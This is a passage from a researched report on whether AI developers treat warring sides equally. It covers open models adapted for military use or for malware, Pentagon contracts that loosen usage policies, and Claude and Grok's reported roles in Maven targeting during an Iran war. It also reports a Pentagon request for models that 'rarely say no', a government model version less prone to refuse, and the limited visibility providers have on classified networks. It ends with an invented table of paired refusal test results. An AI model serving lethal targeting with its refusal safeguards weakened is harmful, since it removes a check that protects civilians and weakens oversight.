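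The PLA academy was involved in the best-known case of military use of an open model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them from the academy, had adapted an early version of Llama, a family of models published by the American company Meta, to build ChatBIT, which was meant to answer military questions. Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company called the work unauthorised, but the researchers already had the model files. Days later Meta exempted American defence and national security agencies and their contractors from the ban, and it later exempted some allied governments.

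Open models have also appeared on both sides of the war in Ukraine, though not always in military roles. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware sent to Ukrainian government bodies. The malware generated its commands using a version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments identify with Russian military intelligence. Alibaba had released the model under the Apache licence, which does not restrict use. But the malware reached Qwen through the hosting platform Hugging Face, and a host can refuse requests even when the developer cannot. On the Ukrainian side, the digital ministry and the mobile operator Kyivstar chose Google's open Gemma model as the basis for a national language model.

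Governments find downloads harder to restrict than services. A commentator cited in Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* suggests that American law might exempt downloading a Chinese open model as a transfer of information, but that paying Moonshot to run the model would look much more like a transaction officials could block.

China's draft export controls of October 2026 also treat open releases leniently. AsiaOne reported that month, in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry", that the draft lists 23 AI technologies and would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The draft does not cover foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. If Beijing adopts this draft, a belligerent could keep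 the Chinese models it has already downloaded, but a developer might need a licence for its next release.

### Whether open release amounts to equal terms

Open release without restrictions on users comes closer to equal terms than any hosted service does. Both armies can have the same file, and so can a clinic in Sudan or a student in Tehran. Open release also helps a developer stay independent of governments. When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic could switch the model off for everyone, but no government can make a developer recall copies already on other people's machines.

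People with the same model file cannot all make equal use of it. Large models need expensive chips, and Recorded Future notes that sanctions and isolation have held back Iran's AI plans. A richer army can run a bigger model, adapt it to its own data and put it into more weapons. The American wireless rules of 1914 similarly put Germany at a disadvantage.

Open release is weakest on abstention. The surgical hospital could treat soldiers from both armies and still refuse an observation post on its roof, but a developer that has published its weights cannot refuse either army anything the model can do. Defenders can answer that publishing is not supplying, and that nobody accuses a chemistry textbook's author of joining a war. The comparison is fair if the developer releases the model to everyone and then leaves it alone, but less convincing if the developer knows that armies are adapting the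 model and goes on to help one of them.

A developer can also publish an older model for everyone and sell a stronger one, with engineers to support it, to its own country's army. Meta's exception shows that a developer can favour one side even when both have the same files, by changing who has permission to use them. Open release gives both sides equal access to one product, but a developer that wants to claim equal terms would have to treat both sides the same in everything else it sells.

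## What usage policies and military contracts allow

Meta's exemption for American forces is typical of the industry. A provider usually has a public usage policy, which binds ordinary customers, and negotiates contracts that replace parts of that policy for selected governments. What an army may do with a model depends mostly on the army's contract, which outsiders can rarely read.

The public rules are strict. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars users from using Claude to develop or test weapons, or to operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also bars them from using Claude to interfere with military bases or track people without their consent, and it counts battlefield management as tracking. These rules also apply to people who use Claude through a cloud company or a reseller. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "weapons development,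 procurement, or use" and any national security or intelligence work that OpenAI has not reviewed and approved.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to make exceptions to their public rules. Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions" for "certain governmental customers" when it judges that the remaining limits and safeguards are adequate. OpenAI grants each exception for a particular partner, use and set of conditions. If the public rules applied to every customer, no army could use the two companies' models for targeting, so both would come close to passing the test of abstention.

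### How the rules loosened

Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited use for "military and warfare". OpenAI then deleted those words, describing the update in its changelog only as clearer and more specific to each service. According to Sumability's *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, the company wanted to be free to discuss cybersecurity tools for protecting critical infrastructure.

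Anthropic followed in June 2024 with narrow exceptions for selected agencies. The terms in Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* let them use Claude for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to detect sabotage campaigns or human trafficking, or to give early warning of military activity. The bans on designing or using weapons and on domestic surveillance stayed in place, as Nossel notes in *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*.

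When Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies in November 2024, most of the military's work with generative AI was small projects and tests, Fortune (2024) reported. Much of it was office work such as labelling and sorting data. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violate international norms. By July, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon.

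OpenAI attributes its change in approach to more capable models, better safeguards and a more dangerous world. Nossel, who used to run the writers' organisation PEN America, thinks that competition and commercial opportunity tend to push ideals aside. Both explanations could be true, and the dates do not distinguish between them.

By early 2026 Anthropic's practice had gone well beyond its 2024 exceptions. Nossel compares those exceptions with the complaint Anthropic filed in March over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. In the complaint, Anthropic said that its limits on destroying critical infrastructure and interfering with military bases did not apply to Claude's work for the American military, and that the government's Claude was "less prone to refuse requests that would be prohibited in the civilian context". The clause on tailored contracts in Anthropic's current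 policy is wide enough to cover such terms, but readers cannot tell from it which governments have them or what they permit.

### What the 2025 contracts asked of the companies

More is public about the four agreements of July 2025, because the news site The Intercept sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in fields from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. CDAO, the Pentagon office that made the awards, listed Palantir's Maven Smart System among the platforms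 it was using to bring AI into the department's work.

The agreements cover much more than the sale of software. Under all four, the company and the military share data with each other. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that the papers appeared to be the first to spell out how closely the two sides collaborate. She was most struck by the terms under which company engineers work "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Such work goes well beyond supplying one side, as the merchant in Article 18 of Hague Convention V does.

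The companies also agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would predict the dangers of their own future models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". In a part of Biddle's article republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. Khlaaf would rather rely on independent assessors. The exercises also put armies on unequal terms, because the Pentagon learns early what the next generation of models will be able to do and no other army has that arrangement.

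### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026 the Pentagon set out to remove AI companies' own limits on its use of their models. According to LexBlog's summary of a memorandum, usage policies should not restrict the department's AI systems more than statute does, and new contracts would permit "any lawful use". Defence secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech that month, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

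A reasonable case for this position is that commanders and elected officials answer for military decisions, and a company that could stop a lawful operation halfway through would hold a power that no voter gave it. But the law allows a great deal. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), said that officials may lawfully buy Americans' personal data from brokers.

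Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the dispute went to court. By September the Pentagon was about to move the last of its classified work off Claude, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, at the end of February. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

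The contract wording is narrower than the red line on weapons. It bars the models from steering autonomous weapons on their own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it forbids only what another rule already forbids. The main such rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, sets a flexible standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

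OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the rules as they stand today, so a later change could not weaken it. But the wording it has published gives the directive's date only beside a duty to test autonomous systems, not in the clause on human control. This could soon matter, because Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told a Senate hearing in May that the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

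OpenAI has a stronger safeguard in how it delivers its models. It runs them only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone, and it argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This would exclude designs like the Russian team's kamikaze swarm, in which each drone was to carry its own small model. It would not by itself stop a model in a data centre from steering drones over a live link. OpenAI's models are already used in a Pentagon contest to build drone swarms that obey spoken orders. They translate the orders into digital instructions, and the company told Bloomberg that this fits its policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*.

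Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon, reported in April, is looser. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a Reuters account, based on reporting by The Information, that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

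The contract terms OpenAI has published do not give it a veto either. The company may end the contract if the government breaks the terms, but a lawful airstrike would not break them, even if OpenAI's staff found it appalling. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and classifiers that surround the model, so in practice it could block some requests. It is unclear what would happen if those filters stopped a lawful military request.

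Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause requesting a model with "minimal refusal rates" in an expanded version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI says that this was an early draft, that it rejected the clause, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version was the signed one, but retracted this hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause, but the Pentagon almost certainly wanted it.

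On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection, a start-up that had yet to release a model. It did not publish the terms. According to SecurityWeek, one unnamed company told reporters that its agreement required human oversight in certain situations. In July Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether any contained narrower language than the Pentagon had offered Anthropic.

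### Limits on a use and limits on a user

A provider can restrict how a model is used, for example by banning its use in fully autonomous weapons, or who may use it, for example by refusing to serve adversaries. A restriction on use can be neutral if it applies to every army, but refusing service to just one side's army cannot be.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules forbid anyone with an ordinary account from using a model to combine satellite images with radar intercepts and rank an enemy's air-defence sites for attack. But whether military planners in the Iran war may do this depends on which side they are on.

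| Provider | American planner | Iranian planner |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed under its military contract, while that lasted | No account and no contract |
| OpenAI | Allowed if lawful, with extra scrutiny of targeting systems | No account, and little prospect of a contract |
| Google | Allowed if lawful | No account |
| xAI | Allowed if lawful | American sanctions forbid the sale |
| Meta (open Llama models) | Allowed by the exemption of November 2024 | Forbidden by Meta's terms, but anyone can copy the files |

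The companies could fairly answer that sanctions leave them no choice about Iran, but they also prefer to side with the United States and its allies. In its Principles for National Security Partnerships, OpenAI says it expects to work with these countries on national security. It argues that the balance of power could shift against democracy if they lacked advanced AI while authoritarian states had it.

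The principles are easier to apply to Iran than to a war between two American partners. OpenAI says that being an ally is not enough, and that it will also consider democratic governance, respect for human rights and the strength of oversight. It might approve both armies, one or neither. If it judged both by criteria set in advance, it would resemble Pictet's impartial person, but not his neutral person, who declines to judge. But OpenAI can also consider "strategic alignment", which is unrelated to how an army behaves.

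Some limits on use also protect people unequally. On 2 March, OpenAI strengthened its Pentagon contract to rule out deliberate surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with data bought from brokers. Anthropic's limit likewise concerned mass surveillance of Americans. Neither rule protects an Iranian doctor in Isfahan from American surveillance. OpenAI's general principles define domestic mass surveillance as a government's surveillance of its own population or others within its jurisdiction. They would therefore bar Iran from using OpenAI's models to watch the same doctor, but the rule on domestic mass surveillance would not bar the United States from doing so.

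The ban on fully autonomous weapons is more even-handed, since it protects whoever the weapon might be aimed at, but it may be temporary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has objected that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons and has offered to help the Pentagon solve the problem. Nossel concludes that Anthropic's refusal could be a matter of principle or a judgement about the current version of Claude. If it is a judgement about the current version, a better model would remove the objection.

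### What a provider can see on a classified network

A provider has to find out about a use before it can stop it. It has classifiers and investigators to detect uses on its own service, but most outsiders have no access to the Pentagon's classified networks. The provider's staff cannot look at the work there without a security clearance, and those who have one may not be able to discuss what they find.

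OpenAI has negotiated more oversight of government use than Google appears to have. It says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines, because it runs and updates the classifiers and has security-cleared engineers and safety researchers working with the government. But it accepts in its principles that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. Google says it provides access to its commercial models under industry-standard terms. The Miami Herald reported that hundreds of Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, warning that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge.

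Scale makes enforcement harder. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, had more than 1.3 million users within five months of its launch, and they generated tens of millions of prompts. In August the department added Grok and ChatGPT to the portal alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). No safety team could read more than a tiny sample of this traffic, so enforcement has to rely on classifiers and the model's own refusals. Tuning a model to refuse less would weaken the second of these checks.

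Contractors add another layer between a provider and the military use of its model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that they had access to it through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic employees voiced alarm when they learned of this use. Their surprise suggests that most people who build a model know little about its military use, though it does not prove that the company's leaders were uninformed.

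If a provider does find a violation, its main remedy is to withdraw. That threat is weaker now that the Pentagon has eight suppliers. The department says it wanted several to avoid depending on one vendor, but according to the Fudan University analysis, this also makes it harder for any single company to enforce its own policy. A provider that withdrew would also lose whatever view it had of the work, while the department could turn to the other seven.

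### Why the red lines leave out target selection

Critics complain that the red lines miss the most likely military use. The limits bar a model from firing a weapon on its own or conducting mass surveillance of Americans, but they don't stop it from proposing whom or what to bomb, as long as a person approves. Warren suspected that the Pentagon intended to use AI this way. She noted that Michael had described the goal of the May agreements as "absolute decision superiority", and she asked whether the department used AI at any stage of target selection and how it checked the results.

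OpenAI says that targeting-related uses are "not categorically disallowed". Its principles call for closer review of systems that automate much of the targeting process, and for human judgement that is meaningful and not just a formality. They allow people to set conditions in advance, such as the type of target, the area and the duration, instead of deciding each action. OpenAI also says AI could make strikes more precise and reduce errors. It thinks a line between offensive and defensive work would fail because the same operation can often count as either.

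Amodei answers that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic kept to two broad limits and did not claim a say over particular operations. Its complaint even cited the military's reliance on Claude in the attack on Iran as evidence of the model's value.

These replies are somewhat persuasive about who should be responsible for a strike. A company in San Francisco is in a poor position to judge whether a bunker is a lawful target, and it would be strange to let it overrule the officer who has to answer for the decision. But the replies don't support a claim to neutrality. Pictet interpreted the ban on taking sides as covering indirect interference in war operations, and a ranked list of targets is at least indirect interference, even if an officer approves every name on it.

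## How general-purpose models have been used to choose targets

A language model may have written the ranked list of targets an officer sees on a screen, or it may only have helped the officer search a list that older software produced. A provider that wants to say it stayed out of the fighting needs to know which happened. The clearest public example is the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform through which American forces used Claude in the Iran war.

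### Maven, step by step

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Maven is the whole Pentagon programme, and the Maven Smart System is the platform that officers use. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000.

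The platform first combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted communications, documents and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Maven also uses military databases such as the Defense Intelligence Agency's (DIA), which contains thousands of possible targets. Each entry has a number and an agency that is supposed to keep it current.

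Computer-vision models then search the imagery for particular kinds of object and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and a person confirms or rejects the label. These models are older than chatbots and make many mistakes. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. An American official has publicly acknowledged using computer vision to find threats in strikes before the Iran war, and the Pentagon later admitted that those strikes caused one civilian casualty. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, identified the victim as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.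 It thinks no military had previously acknowledged civilian harm from AI-assisted strikes.

Palantir connects language models to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. In November 2024, it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to classified networks through this platform. An analyst can type a question in plain English instead of searching each feed, or upload a stack of reports and ask for a summary. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said that language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop possible courses of action. An anonymous official thought language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

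Commanders can also use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). After a strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

Once a user picks a target, Maven proposes aircraft or missiles to strike it and compares their distance, fuel and time to arrive. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that the software also considers weapon stocks and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess whether a strike would be legal. The Decoder attributes these functions to Palantir's system and does not say that Claude performs them.

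People still have to approve each target. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the American process, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff compile possible targets and a "no strike" list of places such as schools, and a specialist matches targets to munitions. A lawyer then advises on the consequences. Planners turn the result into a war plan, and operations staff use it to write orders for individual units. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that approval usually comes from a three-star commander, or someone higher if the target is sensitive.

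Maven shortens several of these steps. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. With fewer people, each target probably gets less human attention, even if the same number of officers approve it.

The company that made the language model is far removed from these officers. Palantir describes its software as able to work with many different models, so an officer might not notice if one replaced another. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg in June that he did not know whether or how the military had used his company's software to select targets in Iran.

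### What Claude did in Venezuela and Iran

There is little evidence about Claude's role in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. The reports rely largely on anonymous sources, and the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, still writes that the military "reportedly" used Claude. CSIS mentions only an unspecified Palantir system, which may not have been Maven. Newser's *Pentagon Got Help From Claude in Iran* repeats the Wall Street Journal's list of the Pentagon's uses of Claude, which include sifting intelligence, flagging targets and running simulated battles, but that list is not specific to the raid.

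Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that military AI is mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, and gives Maduro as an example. Claude may therefore have helped locate Maduro, whose movements American forces were tracking, although Albergotti's remark is about military AI as a whole. Claude likely played some part in the operation, but nobody has shown publicly that it chose anything.

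Much more is known about the campaign in Iran. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) relays a Washington Post report in which three people familiar with the system said that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was providing targeting and target priorities in real time. A week later, The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reported that Maven had suggested targets during planning of the attack, with precise coordinates and an order of importance. By 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

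Maven probably helped on the first day largely by speeding up work on targets that people had already found. The United States had planned for a possible war with Iran for decades, and according to the Israeli military, the two countries spent "thousands of hours" building target lists before the attack. Planners added hundreds of locations in the final weeks.

Defense One gives Claude a smaller role than the Post's early story did. It calls Claude an add-on, because Maven's software for combining data and assessing damage is older than any large language model. It reports that Claude helps the other parts of Maven work together and makes the system easier to operate, but does not recommend targets itself. Albergotti similarly writes that Claude scans and summarises documents, while Maven suggests possible targets. In *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic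 told Channel 4 News that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because most reports of AI-generated lists describe Maven with Claude inside it, while the narrower reports describe Claude alone. Some coverage confuses the two. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that is the number American forces hit. The Post had reported that the combined system suggested hundreds.

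Accounts of Claude's role in the Iran strikes still differ. The Wall Street Journal report that Olson cites lists "target identification" among Claude's own tasks. People around Anthropic have a reason to play down Claude's role, while those who bought or built Maven have a reason to play it up. Most likely, Claude searched, summarised and answered questions, and perhaps helped rank targets, while older databases and detection software supplied most of the locations.

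Even a summary can affect who gets bombed. Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarize twelve reports on a warehouse, and the model leaves out the one that mentions families living next door. The officer who approves the strike may never learn about them, even though the model did not recommend anything.

### Grok in a court filing

The only sworn evidence from an official about a named model concerns xAI's Grok. In a June 2026 statement to a federal court in Mississippi, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the military "relies on derivatives" of xAI's commercial products called the Grok Gov Model, Common Dreams reported. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* reports that he also said the Maven Smart System had "enabled" American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He credited Grok with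 "greatly increased operational efficiency".

These statements support less than eWeek's headline suggests. Stanley attributed the strikes to Maven, and in the quoted passages he does not say what Grok did in them. He could have meant that it proposed targets or that it saved staff time on paperwork. The government submitted the statement to support its case, so it had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

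The statement is also hard to reconcile with CSIS's account, in which Claude had so far powered the language features of the Maven Smart System and it was unclear whether any rival would join it. Grok may run in another part of the Maven programme, which is larger than the platform, or it may have joined the platform after the first days of the war. Until the Pentagon gives more detail, the safest reading is that Grok supported the targeting effort against Iran in some way that the Pentagon considered valuable.

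### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, 28 February, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The school had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents, who were on their way to collect their children.

The most careful count of the dead is by Airwars, reported in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars identified 157 people by name, of whom 123 were children no older than 13 and 34 were adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media have given figures as high as 182.

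The building had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016 and that it had its own entrance. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. People reviewed the site several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. According to Futurism, sources told the New York Times that Central Command officers then used the outdated DIA data to create coordinates for the strike.

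The Pentagon had also weakened one of its safeguards. Wes Bryant, who worked at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts under Hegseth stopped the office's work on updating the lists of places that must not be hit. He said it was well known when he worked there that the lists were out of date.

Three sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets also had built-in alerts about old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources said that senior commanders went ahead anyway for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, the commanders already had enough information to know that the entry needed checking.

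The official inquiry moved slowly. A preliminary finding in March held the United States responsible, and a general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. Cohen reported for CNN in July (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*) that Central Command had kept the findings to itself for months and that the DIA had not been asked for the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. An American official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace that review. President Trump said that month that he doubted a conclusive report was possible, but conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause.

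Evidence about AI's role is weaker. The Post reported that Maven identified the targets for the campaign, so it may well have processed the school site. Investigators asked whether any AI model was to blame, but officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human error. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying the compound had probably been on an American target list for years and analysts had failed to notice or record the changes there. Klare writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without enough human supervision, but he also calls AI's role unclear. These reports do not establish whether Maven moved the site up the list or whether anyone asked Claude about it.

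Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a simple internet search would have revealed the school. That is true of a model told to search the internet, but a model searching only the databases connected to Maven would have missed the 2019 note, just as the officers did.

The evidence suggests that a chatbot did not mistake a school for a base, but it is harder to rule out that AI contributed by speeding up the campaign. Defense One argues that Maven let planners produce targets faster than people could check them. CNN's sources give a slightly different account, in which commanders chose to skip checks that the software had prompted them to do. Commanders could have skipped checks with paper files too, but a system that could supply hundreds of targets a day must have made it more tempting.

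### Other armies

Israel also uses Maven, according to five people who spoke to The Washington Post. By 11 March, Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets in Iran. The Post reported that Claude powers part of the American version of Maven, but the paper could not establish how far the two armies used that version for joint operations. Claude may therefore have helped with Israeli strikes, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

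The best-documented Chinese case is still that of the PLA-linked researcher who used Claude for air-defence suppression software. The work was a simulation, and no one fired at its targets in Taiwan.

Ukrainian companies have used narrower software that helps drones recognise objects. One drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting captured fewer than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. Livingstone writes that the companies are also cautious because they risk hitting civilians. These are specialised vision systems, so their use is weak evidence about chatbots. Their makers know exactly what the systems are for and cannot claim to be selling a general tool.

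### Supplying a tool and contributing to a strike

It seems reasonable to say that a general-purpose tool contributes to a particular strike when its output concerns the target and is used in the decision to attack it. If an officer asks a language model which of six radar sites to hit first, the answer is specific to those sites. Almost any supplier to an army contributes to its strikes in some sense, including the companies that provide its headquarters with electricity and word processors, but those products work the same way whatever the army is targeting.

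By this standard, Claude is a general tool when a quartermaster uses it to rewrite a travel form, but it contributes to a strike when an analyst uses it to summarise the intelligence on a command bunker. This is true even if both use the same account and the provider charges the same price.

Whether the provider is responsible for that contribution also depends on what it knew and what it did to the model. Anthropic's chief executive may not know about any particular strike. But Anthropic had agreed to provide Claude to the Pentagon through Palantir, and Maven's purpose was publicly known. Anthropic's ignorance of individual strikes results largely from a delivery arrangement it accepted. Anthropic also said its government version was less likely to refuse requests, so it had adapted the model to its customer. This goes further than selling the same product to everyone and having no later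 contact with buyers.

Anthropic fails the test of abstention in the Iran campaign. Even on the narrowest account, in which Claude only summarised documents and helped officers navigate Maven, it handled material about particular targets, with Anthropic's agreement, in a system built to attack them. xAI probably fails too, because a senior official credited a government version of Grok with making the targeting effort more efficient. There is too little evidence about the Venezuelan raid to tell whether Claude's work concerned the target or only the background.

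Anthropic's model was part of the campaign whether or not it processed anything about the school in Minab, so the strike there doesn't change this result. An accurate strike on the naval base next door would have counted against abstention just as much. The school strike does raise the question of responsibility for the children's deaths, and the evidence so far points to the officers who relied on old data and ignored the warnings.

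The Iran-linked user's naval handbooks also concerned particular targets, but Anthropic never agreed to that work and closed the account when it found out. No provider could pass a test of abstention that counted every stranger's misuse of its service as a failure. A fair version of the test would consider what a provider agreed to and what it knowingly allowed to continue.

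## Whether a model gives both sides the same answers

Two armies could have the same access to a model under the same rules and still get different help from it. The model may refuse one army's requests more often or give it worse advice. To pass the test of equal terms, a provider therefore has to check the model's answers as well as its customer list and contracts.

Some of the unevenness starts in the training data. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) warns of bias in military systems whose data over- or under-represent certain ages, dialects, genders or skin colours. A system trained on too few recordings of one dialect will probably misjudge its speakers more often, and in a war those speakers may all live on the same side. Language models also pick up preferences for some countries over others. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found these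 preferences in two American models, a Chinese one and a Russian one, and simple attempts to remove them had a limited effect.

### Swapping the countries

The cleanest way to look for such a preference is to ask a model the same question twice and change only the countries. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) did this with 5,600 pairs of requests. In one scenario, set in 2028, Russian forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to hit a single suspected militant, and kill 106 Ukrainian civilians. The other version swaps the two countries. The model must classify the act under international law, rate its severity, or argue the case for one side.

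The researchers ran the pairs on seven open-weight models from American, European and Chinese developers. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two answers in each pair for differences in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, and scored the pair from 0 (no difference) to 15. As a control, the researchers also used invented countries and pairs of real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany.

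All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. The average gap ranged from 0.50 points for Google's Gemma 4 to 2.11 for one of Alibaba's two Qwen3.5 models. The models treated China and Taiwan most unevenly, followed by Russia and Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, and Iran and Israel. Both Qwen models were much less even when China was one of the countries.

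Much of the unevenness in the Qwen models came from replies that rejected the scenario, for example by objecting that the events had never happened. The smaller Qwen model did this for only one of the two countries in 22.3 per cent of the conflict pairs. Abboud and colleagues suspect that, given what the model knows about the two countries, it finds one version plausible and the reverse implausible. If so, the cause is not loyalty to a country, but the user who asks about the implausible version still gets less help. OpenAI's larger open model had the lowest score partly because it often refused both versions, which is even-handed but doesn't help either user.

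These differences are real but modest. On a ten-point severity scale, the two ratings in a pair differed by an average of 0.37 points for countries in conflict and 0.22 for the controls, although most ratings were so close to ten that they had little room to differ. The models were also inconsistent when only the opening sentence changed. The overall score measures how unevenly a model treats two countries, but not which one it favours.

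In one of the study's side experiments, which comes closer to the position of two opposing officers, the researchers told the models the user's nationality. This often changed the answers, but the net tilt towards the user's own country was small and statistically significant in only one model. All the tests were in English and concerned legal analysis, so they are indirect evidence about how a model would treat requests for military help from two opposing headquarters.

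### A worked example

A provider could run a paired test on refusals, which probably matter more to an army than tone does. For example, a tester could write 100 requests of the kind a headquarters might send, such as one to summarise a report on a bridge. The tester would send each request twice, once as an officer of North and once as an officer of South, swapping the two countries' names throughout.

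| Invented results | South's request answered | South's request refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North's request answered | 67 | 15 | 82 |
| North's request refused | 3 | 15 | 18 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The model refused 18 of North's 100 requests and 30 of South's, a gap of 12 percentage points. It treated the two officers alike in 82 pairs. In the other 18, it refused only South 15 times and only North 3 times.

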